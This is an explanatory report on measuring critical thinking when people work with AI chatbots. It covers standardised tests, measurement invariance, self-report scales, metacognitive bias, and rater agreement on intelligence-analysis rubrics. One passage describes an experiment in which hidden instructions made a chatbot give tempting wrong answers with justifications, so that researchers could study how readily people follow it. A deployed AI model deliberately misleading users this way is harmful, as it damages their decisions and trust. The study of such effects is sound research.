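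The makers told Possin that they train graders on real student answers at every level of the scale, and that graders can credit any valid point. They dismissed his criticisms as "ad hoc". A few published examples are weak evidence about thousands of answers, but the makers chose these examples to show what good work looks like. If graders do reward fluent prose this much, an essay polished by a chatbot will score higher than its reasoning deserves.

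### What else the scores reflect

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a critical thinking score partly reflects general intelligence. It also reflects reading ability. Pearson calls its own Watson-Glaser a verbal ability test, and reading dozens of short passages under a time limit is harder for someone working in a second language.

The Halpern test has the best evidence of measuring something more than general cognitive ability. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* describes work by Butler and colleagues in which people took the test and reported which of 134 bad outcomes had happened to them, such as having unprotected sex or regretting a social media post. Higher scorers reported fewer bad outcomes. The correlation was −0.33, so test scores account for about 11% of the variation in how many outcomes people reported. The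 scores also predicted outcomes better than a measure of general cognitive ability could alone. Butler (2024), in *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking*, reviews similar research on health, money, work and relationships.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that better thinking prevented the bad outcomes, because a cautious person may take more care with both test questions and what she posts. This doubt is stronger for the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). One study cited in *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) found that CRT scores predicted real-life decision outcomes, but not beyond what personality and decision-making style already predicted. Researchers also dispute whether the CRT measures reflection or just skill with numbers, and some have written a verbal version without mathematics.

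Most of the evidence supporting the Watson-Glaser comes from its publisher, Pearson. Ejiogu, Yang and colleagues (2006) found in *Understanding the Relationship Between Critical Thinking and Job Performance* that higher scorers got better ratings from their supervisors on several aspects of their work. Pearson also reports a link between scores and course grades. Possin accepts that such results explain why employers like the test, but objects that people who are simply good at taking tests might also do well at work and in class.

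Each test covers only some of the skills that make up critical thinking. Possin notes that the Watson-Glaser leaves out arguments by analogy, the misuse of definitions, and fallacies such as using one word in two senses. According to *The Nature and Measure of Critical Thinking*, the newer version of the Collegiate Learning Assessment covers scientific and quantitative reasoning, the Halpern test covers verbal reasoning, and the Ennis-Weir covers the ability to offer good reasons. Two sound tests can therefore rank the same people differently. *Neural Correlates of Belief-Bias Reasoning as Predictors of Critical Thinking* describes an experiment that used two tests so that the results wouldn't depend on the quirks of either.

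Hardly any of the tests require people to find evidence. The passage in a multiple-choice test already contains the information needed to answer, so the test doesn't measure whether an analyst would overlook the election when writing a memo on grain exports.

### How much people normally improve

*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) pooled studies of how students' critical thinking changes during college. It found substantial gains of roughly 0.6 standard deviations over a student's time at college. Efforts to teach critical thinking across an entire curriculum did not necessarily add to these gains in the long run.

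A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues combined 341 results from standardised tests and found that teaching aimed at critical thinking had an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, use this and an earlier review by Abrami's group to conclude that explicit teaching with guided practice in argument works, but that students carry the skill over to other subjects only if teachers plan for it.

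Estimates of how much students learn can differ a great deal even with the same test. Arum and Roksa's *Academically Adrift* (2011) used the Collegiate Learning Assessment at 24 colleges and universities and found that students gained only 0.18 standard deviations over their first two years. deBoer replies in *Study of the Week* that later research with the same test found much more learning.

These figures indicate roughly how much scores might change over a few months of chatbot use. A gain of 0.6 standard deviations over eight semesters averages less than 0.08 per semester. A well-designed course might produce a gain of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. For a difference of 0.1, they need nearly 1,600. Giving everyone a pretest reduces these numbers, by almost two thirds if the pretest correlates at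 0.8 with the final test. But many studies of AI and critical thinking are far too small to detect a normal gain, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that AI has no effect.

### What the score means when an AI is present

Suppose 100 analysts take the Watson-Glaser alone, another 100 take it with a chatbot, and the second group scores higher. This would show a difference in critical thinking only if the test had *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score reflects the same ability in both groups. In particular, people of equal ability should get the same score on average, whichever group they are in:

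$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta, g] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta$ is the person's ability and $g$ is the group. When researchers translate a test, for example, they check whether each question is equally hard for French and German speakers of equal overall ability. If one question is much harder in German, the translation may be at fault.

A chatbot breaks this condition by raising people's scores without changing their ability. It can also shrink the differences between people. Three analysts who would score 50, 65 and 80% alone might score 90, 91 and 92% with a chatbot. Subtracting an average "AI bonus" would not recover their abilities, because the 15-point gaps have shrunk to one point, which is much smaller than the ordinary noise in the test. If all three copied the chatbot's answers, their scores would contain no information about the analysts.

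Scores on tests taken with AI assistance may fairly measure assisted performance, but whether they measure critical thinking depends on what people do with the AI's answers.

### When the task becomes checking

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals saw 15 Watson-Glaser questions, three from each part of the test, and judged whether GPT-5's response to each was correct. Each response included an answer and a step-by-step explanation. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact but added an error to the conclusion.

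The researchers estimated how often people judged correctly, depending on the length of the response:

| AI's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |

Someone who agreed with every response would score 8 out of 15 without reading any of them. The participants did barely better. The estimates in the table come to about 8.7, assuming the three lengths were equally common among the right and wrong responses.

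The total therefore doesn't show how poorly people told right responses from wrong ones. On the same assumption, they accepted about 77% of the right responses and 64% of the wrong ones. The 14-point gap is a more informative score, since someone who accepted every response would get zero.

Even this gap doesn't measure quite the same thing as the Watson-Glaser. Only the conclusions were wrong, so people could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Noticing this takes attention, but not necessarily the ability to solve the problem. A good reasoner might also have followed the explanation, agreed with it and missed the error by skimming the last line.

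Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group answering the questions without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI made anyone's answers better or worse. They suggest that people may catch errors best in medium-length responses. But only seven responses were wrong, two or three at each of the three lengths, and the medium ones may just have contained the most obvious errors.

### A chatbot that is wrong on purpose

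In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. They randomly assigned 121 participants to work without AI and 238 to have optional use of a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

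People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they consulted it on only about half of the problems. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%).

The same person could thus look like a strong or a weak reasoner depending on the chatbot. If these rates held for any mix of right and wrong answers, and the chatbot were right on a share $q$ of the problems, people would solve on average

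$$31.5 + 39.5q$$

per cent of them. With a chatbot that was right 36% of the time, they would do exactly as well as people working alone. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably stop consulting a chatbot that was usually wrong. But it shows why an assisted score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI was.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern of adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the problems wrong. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% for people working alone to 31.5% for those who could consult the chatbot when it was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on problems where people didn't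 open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where they did.

In a third experiment, run online with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced surrender but did not eliminate it.

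Their accuracy figures are less encouraging. Everyone also attempted one problem without the chatbot, and the people with incentives and feedback did much better on it too, at 64% against 42%. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 46%, and the others 31%. So wrong advice lowered the motivated group's accuracy by about 19 points and the others' by about 12. The difference between those drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that trying harder made wrong advice less harmful.

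In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test did better. An assisted score on these problems therefore reflects attitudes to AI as well as the ability to resist a tempting answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test wasn't designed to measure those attitudes, though they may be worth measuring in a study of how people work with chatbots.

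### Familiar questions and second sittings

Language models may also have been trained on questions from these tests, many of which are in print, sometimes with their answers. Possin's critique, for example, reproduces several Watson-Glaser questions with the official answers. A model that had learned the answer key might repeat the key's mistakes, such as giving a minimum of 550 pupils.

Writing new questions solves only part of this problem, since current models can answer most new questions of the same type. The online Watson-Glaser draws its questions from a large pool, which makes it harder for candidates to share answers. But Pearson describes the test as suitable for use without supervision, and an unsupervised candidate can paste any question into a chatbot. Anyone who wants an unassisted score now has to supervise the test.

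People can improve on a second sitting just because they know the format or remember the questions. The University of Hong Kong's *Critical thinking assessment* explains that the Watson-Glaser has two long forms, A and B, which are supposed to be equivalent and so let researchers measure change. Using both avoids repeating questions, though people will still know the format better the second time. If one form is easier, that could also look like a change in ability. Researchers can guard against this by giving half the group form A first and the other half form B first.

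Zahra and colleagues' study shows what can go wrong without a comparison group. Fourteen undergraduates took a one-semester statistics course with ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". They were supposed to think about each problem alone, discuss it with ChatGPT, and then report what had changed in their thinking. They took the Watson-Glaser before and after the course. Their average percentiles in the test's three areas went from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments, and went from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the students' confidence in their statistical skills rose on every question.

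Zahra and colleagues take this to mean that one semester of such teaching "does not move standardized critical thinking". They suggest that students mostly used ChatGPT to confirm their answers rather than challenge them, which may well be true. But the test results can't establish that the teaching had no effect. The students' percentiles had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. If their scores on the two sittings correlated at 0.7, the average of 14 students would typically shift by about 6 points by chance. At the rate Huber and Kuncel found, an ordinary semester of college would raise an average student by about 3 points, which is too small a gain for the pilot to have detected.

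It also can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT, since familiarity with the test may have raised the second scores and tiredness at the end of the semester may have lowered them. Zahra and colleagues plan to add comparison groups to later versions.

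## Self-reports and confidence

Asking people about their own thinking is much easier than testing it. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no answer key, and people can fill it in about their real work. It can also reveal things that finished work can't, such as whether an analyst who passed on a chatbot's paragraph unedited copied it blindly or checked it carefully and found nothing to change.

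Self-reports can record three things: effort (how hard the work felt), habits (what a person usually does, such as checking sources) and ability (how well she thinks she reasons, or how many questions she thinks she got right). These can change separately. Someone may check every figure a chatbot gives her, find this easy, and still be bad at spotting a weak inference. In the statistics course run by Zahra and colleagues, the students' confidence in their skills rose on every question, but their critical thinking scores did not measurably improve.

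### Effort at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of this use and kept 936 examples in total. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, such as recalling facts, breaking down a problem and evaluating ideas, from "much less effort" to "much more effort". They also rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

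People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, and said that overall, critical thinking took less effort with AI. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. People with more confidence in themselves also tended to report more effort, especially in evaluating and applying the AI's responses.

Fortune (2025) reported that people who rely heavily on ChatGPT and similar tools tend to show "weaker critical thinking", which suggests a loss of ability that Lee and colleagues didn't test for. They asked people to compare the effort of doing a task with AI to that of doing the same kind of task without it. If a chatbot finds ten years of harvest figures in a minute, an analyst will truthfully report less effort, but her answer doesn't show whether she could still find the figures herself. Only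 an unaided test with a comparison group could show a loss of ability.

The link with confidence in AI is also hard to interpret. People may trust AI more on easy or unimportant tasks, which need less checking anyway, so some of the reduced scrutiny may have been sensible. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the broad type of task and for people's general tendency to reflect, but their only indication of a task's difficulty was people's own confidence.

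The survey also used a broad idea of critical thinking. Before answering, participants read examples of it, such as checking the tone of a generated email. These helped them recognise critical thinking in their own work, but probably also influenced what they counted. One teacher noticed that an AI-generated picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt. That was sensible, but very different from weighing evidence for a conclusion. The 114 people who described checking AI's claims against outside sources came closer to doing that. Lee and colleagues say they studied "enaction", meaning actions that are signs of critical thinking, because people find it difficult to observe their own thinking directly.

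### A questionnaire about habits

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a questionnaire that asks what people usually do with AI. People rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements form three groups, or *factors*:

- Verification has five statements about checking AI's sources and accuracy.
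- Motivation has four about trying to understand how AI produces its answers.
- Reflection has four about AI's effects on society, ethics and the environment.

The total is the average of the three group scores. Lau and colleagues developed and tested the scale in six studies:

| Study | People | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 judges | Write and select statements | 90 statements cut to 27 |
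| 2 | 270 | Find statements that people answer alike | 13 statements in three factors |
| 3 | 376 | Confirm the factors and compare with other measures | Internal consistency 0.88 |
| 4 | 290 | Repeat this with AI users | Internal consistency 0.92 |
| 5 | 92 and 122 | Retest after one week and two weeks | Correlations 0.70 and 0.65 |
| 6 | 191 | Compare with behaviour in two tasks | Weak links in the expected direction |

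*Internal consistency* is the degree to which people's answers to different statements correlate. The figures here are high, but some of the statements are nearly the same. Someone who agrees with "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" will almost certainly agree that she often checks whether it is correct.

The retest figures are lower. At a retest reliability of 0.65, two scores from a person whose habits haven't changed would typically differ by about 0.84 standard deviations. The scale can therefore compare large groups, but it can't reliably show that one analyst has become careless.

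The sixth study tested whether the scale predicts behaviour. A chatbot presented 12 statements, half of them false, and people marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Some statements came with a link to a relevant page, and others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People who scored one point higher on the scale were 6.9 percentage points more accurate, which is less than one extra right answer out of 12. Scale scores accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy.

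Most of this advantage came from the six statements without a useful link. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. This may be true, but "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so people more willing to guess would also have scored higher. The researchers also didn't measure what people already knew about the topics.

Right after the task, people reported how many of the statements they had checked. Scale scores accounted for 2% of the variation in these reports, which is disappointing for a measure of checking habits. However, the researchers had told people they didn't need search engines or other AI tools, which may have discouraged even habitual checkers.

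There is little evidence that the scale measures reasoning in general. In the third study, high scorers did no better than low scorers on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, and perhaps slightly worse. Lau and colleagues reply that this test depends heavily on intelligence, numeracy and having seen the questions before. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that people who report good habits reason well.

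The scale's strongest correlation, 0.70, was with an older questionnaire on critical thinking. But Lau and colleagues had adapted some of their initial statements from that questionnaire, so we would expect people to describe themselves similarly on both. Reflection on AI's wider effects also makes up a third of the total score. An analyst who checks every grain figure but never thinks about AI's effect on the environment will score lower than an equally careful colleague who does think about it. A ministry that mainly cares about checking should use the verification score alone.

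In the fourth study, scores were unrelated to a measure of people's desire to look good (a correlation of 0.01). This is reassuring for anonymous research, but analysts whose manager will read their answers have more reason to exaggerate.

### Guessing one's own score

Self-reports of ability are easier to check, because researchers can ask people how many questions they got right and compare that with their actual scores. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants with AI had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question. The second study added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurately guessing their own scores.

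| Group | People | Average solved | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about 3.6 questions in the second study. The gain was similar in the first study, which compared participants with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in earlier research. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than people using it.

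In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with it. That doesn't support the title of a news item on this research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, published by HIIT, a joint institute of the University of Helsinki and Aalto University. The comparison between the groups is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Still, the results suggest that ChatGPT improved people's scores without making them any better or worse at judging how well they had done.

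When people estimate how well they did on AI-assisted work, they are partly estimating how good the AI is. In the first study, people thought ChatGPT would have solved about 17 or 18 questions by itself, roughly four more than it did. In written comments, 59% described relying heavily on it. If people mostly copied its answers, their overestimate of their own performance may reflect too much faith in ChatGPT rather than in their own reasoning.

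### Whether weaker performers still overestimate more

People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores by more than people who do well. This pattern, the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, can arise partly from arithmetic. If everyone guesses 17, someone who scored 10 overestimates by 7 and someone who scored 16 overestimates by 1, even if neither has any insight into their performance.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore used a statistical model. If $\theta$ is a person's skill, the model's expected shares of right answers are

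$$\text{actual} = \Phi(\theta), \qquad \text{guessed} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function that converts skill into a share between 0 and 1. A positive $b$ means that people generally overestimate themselves. A larger noise term $\sigma$ means that people's guesses follow their skill less closely. When $\sigma$ is above 1, it pulls guesses towards 50%, so weaker performers overestimate most.

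In the first study, $\sigma$ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for people who used ChatGPT. In the second, $\sigma$ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and 1.13 was not clearly different from 1. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI.

In the first study's raw scores, the lowest-scoring group with ChatGPT still overestimated its score by 4.5 questions, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. The claim that the effect disappeared therefore depends on the model used to analyze the scores. "Skill" here means performance with ChatGPT's help, so the result doesn't show how well people who reason poorly on their own understand their limits.

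Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their scores more. One of the researchers told HIIT that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the evidence for this is weak. In the second study, the correlation between technical understanding of AI and overestimation was only 0.20. The literacy measure was also a questionnaire, so people who overestimate their test performance may also overestimate their knowledge of AI.

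### Bias and sensitivity

People can misjudge their own answers because of bias or poor sensitivity. *Metacognitive bias* is the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is the ability to be more confident about right answers than wrong ones. A common measure of sensitivity is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that the person was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

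Suppose two analysts, Mara and Jonas, each answer ten questions and get six right:

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 90% | 70% | 82% | +22 points | 1.0 |
| Jonas | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

Jonas is perfectly calibrated because he is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. But if their manager has time to recheck only four answers, Jonas's confidence doesn't help the manager choose which ones. Mara is far too confident, but the four answers she is least confident in are the four she got wrong. If a chatbot made her 5 percentage points more confident in every answer, her bias would grow but her sensitivity would stay the same.

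In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones only a little better than chance, both with ChatGPT (average AUC 0.62) and without it (0.61). The ChatGPT group was more confident whether it was right or wrong. Its confidence averaged 86 out of 100 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 for people without AI.

That scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 86 isn't necessarily a claim to be right 86% of the time. Researchers can use such ratings to measure sensitivity, which depends only on their order, but not bias. To measure bias, they should ask participants for the probability that they are right or, as Fernandes and colleagues also did, for an estimate of how many answers they got right.

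People don't overestimate themselves on every task. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared five conditions, including one without AI and one with ordinary AI help. Participants predicted their scores on a final six-question test. On average they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. Neither these errors nor sensitivity differed significantly across the five conditions, though this doesn't show that AI had no effect.

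The researchers could calculate sensitivity for only 401 of the 704 people, because the others got every question right or every question wrong. This is a problem for studies of assisted work, because if a chatbot helps people answer almost everything correctly, they give too few wrong answers to show whether they would notice a mistake.

### What self-reports can add to a test

When two groups score the same, reported effort can show whether one of them found the work easier. Easier work is a benefit if its quality does not fall, and a ministry could reasonably introduce a chatbot for that reason alone. Researchers should ask about effort soon after the task, before people forget what they did.

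Questions about habits can help explain a change in scores. If analysts do worse on an unaided test after three months with a chatbot, they may report that they stopped reading the original sources. This would only suggest a cause, but the ministry could test it by requiring some analysts, chosen at random, to read the sources first.

Asking a specific question, such as "Did you open the harvest report?", is probably more useful than asking whether someone thought critically. Researchers can check some answers against computer records. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, about three quarters of the 11,944 messages that participants sent to ChatGPT were largely copies of the test questions. This fits what many participants said about relying on ChatGPT, although the messages don't show how carefully they read the replies.

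Confidence ratings are most useful when researchers know the right answers, because they can then measure bias and sensitivity directly. Researchers could measure both before and after a period of chatbot use, on new questions that people answer alone, to see whether people had become better judges of their own work. Without the right answers, a rise in confidence could mean that people had improved or that they had become more overconfident.

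## Rubrics and agreement between raters

A *rubric* lists criteria and describes the levels of quality for each. Someone other than the author scores the work by choosing the level that fits it best on each criterion. The trade ministry's manager gave the two grain memos a 5 and a 4 without a rubric. A rubric would have made the reasons for those scores easier to see, but a second manager could still have interpreted the criteria differently.

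### The US intelligence standards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress passed a law calling for common standards of analysis and regular reviews of finished intelligence reports. The law also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which issued the standards as Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has nine "tradecraft standards" for written analysis. The short names below are the ones analysts use informally, according to Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024).

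| Standard | What a rater might look for in the grain memo |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | How reliable the harvest figures are |
| Uncertainty | How likely export restrictions are, and why the analyst isn't sure |
| Distinguishing | A clear line between what sources reported and what the analyst assumes or concludes |
| Alternatives | Other plausible outcomes, such as an export tax |
| Relevance | What restrictions would mean for the ministry |
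| Logic | A clear main message with evidence for it, and an acknowledgement of evidence against it |
| Consistency | Whether the conclusion differs from that of earlier memos |
| Accuracy | A precise judgment that doesn't dodge the question |
| Visual | A chart or map where one would help |

Raters often can't know whether a forecast will come true, so "accuracy" here mostly means that the analyst has committed to a clear judgment. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also defines probability words numerically, with "likely" and "probable" both meaning 55% to 80%, so someone can later check how often events that analysts called likely took place.

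ODNI's reviewers apply the standards with a separate rating scale, which is not public. Tim van Gelder, who directs an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Melbourne, describes it as a 26-page document with about two pages on each standard. Raters score most standards as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), and explain their ratings in comments. They rate accuracy as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", with no numbers. Two raters assess each report and can agree on a joint rating, which a third rater then checks.

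The document doesn't say whether to combine the ratings into one score. Van Gelder points out that adding them makes every standard optional. With eight standards worth up to 3 points each, a memo with terrible logic could still score 21 out of 24. Multiplying the ratings would prevent this, but a memo without charts might then get zero. Another option is a rule, such as requiring an excellent memo to have excellent logic and be at least good on every other standard. The right rule may depend on the kind of report.

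Bishop writes that analysis has steadily improved as judged by this scale. Some of the improvement may come from analysts knowing the scale better, since ODNI has given out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards. A rise in scores on the same rubric doesn't show whether analysts are reasoning better or complying better with the standards.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is *percent agreement*, the share of texts they rate the same. It can be high even when raters agree barely more often than they would by chance. Suppose two managers each sort the same 100 memos into acceptable and unacceptable. Each accepts 90, and they agree on 84. If each had chosen 90 memos to accept at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average, because they would both have accepted 81 and both rejected 1.

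*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value makes sense here because each manager rejected ten memos, but only two were the same. Kappa also depends on the mix of memos, however. If each manager had accepted half of them, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

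In its basic form, kappa treats a disagreement between good and excellent as seriously as one between poor and excellent. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. For total scores, such as 14 and 17 points out of 24, researchers more often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into variation between the pieces of work, $V_{\text{work}}$, and variation that comes from the raters, $V_{\text{noise}}$. For one rater, and for the average of $k$ raters, it is

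$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{V_{\text{work}}}{V_{\text{work}} + V_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{V_{\text{work}}}{V_{\text{work}} + V_{\text{noise}}/k}$$

Averaging helps because one rater's harsh score and another's generous one partly cancel out. The ICC for averaged scores is therefore always higher than the ICC for a single rater, and a study that reports only "the ICC" without saying which may mislead readers. If the ministry will have one manager score each memo, the single-rater figure applies, even if the researchers used fifteen raters to estimate it.

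Evaluators can also choose whether to measure *consistency* or *absolute agreement* between raters. If one manager always gives three points less than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never agree. The difference matters when different managers score different memos, because analysts scored by a strict manager would be at a disadvantage.

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested how well people agree when they use the intelligence rating scale. The reports in the study came from CREATE, a programme in which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had four university teams build online platforms where groups of analysts could reason together. On the Melbourne team's platform, SWARM, users wrote reports on invented intelligence problems, commented on one another's work and rated it.

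The 15 raters had postgraduate training in the arts or humanities and experience of marking essays, but had never used the scale. They spent two hours practising on sample reports, comparing scores and settling on a shared reading of the criteria. Then each of them scored the same 64 reports alone over four days. The researchers left out the consistency standard, since there were no earlier reports to compare with, and added up the other eight ratings. (They give the maximum total as 31, but the points they describe add up to 23.)

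The ICC for a single rater, measuring absolute agreement, was 0.366, so only about 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. Averaging the scores of three raters raised the ICC to 0.608, and averaging fifteen raised it to 0.897.

We can predict most of this improvement from the single-rater figure alone. Dividing the noise by $k$ in the formula above gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, where $r$ is the reliability of one rater:

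$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.366$, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts an ICC of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. The measured figures for small groups are slightly lower. Marcoci and colleagues averaged the ICC over every possible group of each size, and a few groups with very poor agreement can pull that average down. The interval for three raters runs from 0.42 to 0.80, so it matters which three people the ministry picks.

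All of these figures also depend on how much the reports differ in quality. If a new set of reports had half the variance in quality and the raters were just as noisy, the single-rater ICC would fall from 0.37 to 0.22, because the raters would have smaller differences to detect. This could happen if a chatbot brought everyone's memos up to a similar standard. Marcoci and colleagues don't think their own reports were too similar, because SWARM users had given 40 of them scores from 10 to 85 out of 100.

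### What noisy scores do to a study

Rater noise widens the spread of scores, so a real difference between two groups looks smaller when expressed in standard deviations. This is called *attenuation*. If the noise is unrelated to which group a memo comes from,

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r}$$

Suppose AI use improves reasoning by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. With one rater per memo, the scores have a reliability $r$ of 0.366, so the observed effect would be about $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.366} = 0.30$ standard deviations. With perfectly reliable scores, researchers would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With noisy scores they need about $63/r$ per group, or 172 with one rater. The table applies this formula to the reliabilities that Marcoci and colleagues measured, assuming that each person writes one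 memo.

| Raters per memo | Measured ICC | Predicted ICC | Observed effect | People per group | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – | 0.30 | 172 | 344 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 126 | 504 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 103 | 618 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 82 | 984 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 70 | 2,100 |

Using three raters per memo instead of one would reduce the number of participants needed by 138 but require 274 more ratings. At the pace of these raters, who scored 16 short reports a day, that is about 17 extra days of work. The extra work is worthwhile if each participant is an analyst who gives up an afternoon. Going from six raters to fifteen more than doubles the ratings and reduces the number of participants needed by only 24.

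If participants are cheap to recruit and raters are expensive to hire, one rating per memo is the better choice, because the comparison only needs reliable group averages. Researchers should randomly divide each group's memos among several raters. Otherwise the result might depend on one rater's liking for chatbot prose. A ministry that wants to judge individual memos needs several raters for each one.

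### What the raters found difficult

After the scoring, the raters filled in a questionnaire and discussed the scale for three hours. Their main complaint was that the scale rewarded "box-ticking". For example, an author could earn points by putting assumptions under a separate heading, even if the assumptions were badly chosen. Some raters awarded those points and others marked such reports down, which is one way the same text can get different scores.

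They also found that the standards overlapped. Reports that were excellent at separating information from assumptions usually did well on alternatives too, so one strength could raise the score twice. Van Gelder makes a similar point about alternatives and logic. In much intelligence work, arguing for one explanation largely means showing that it is better than the others, so a rater can hardly judge one standard without the other. Some standards also combined qualities that don't always occur together. An analyst may describe her sources carefully and say nothing about her methods, but the rater has to give a single rating for both.

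Another complaint was that the scale penalised people for attempting more. An analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake could get a lower rating. Marcoci and colleagues worry that this would encourage analysts to avoid risks. One rater objected that a report could score highly without answering the question.

The raters were only moderately positive about how well the scale separated reasoning from writing, which IARPA considered important. Of the 14 who answered a question about this, eight called the scale fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful. The instructions said to ignore writing style, but one rater, also an editor, replied that punctuation and word choice can change the meaning of an argument.

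These weaknesses matter more when an analyst uses a chatbot, which can add a section on alternatives or a paragraph on source quality in seconds. If raters only check that the section exists, the score will rise whether or not the analyst considered any alternatives. Intelligence agencies may soon face this problem routinely, because IARPA's *REASON* programme aims to give analysts automatic suggestions about evidence and reasoning while they write.

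### Dropping a criterion

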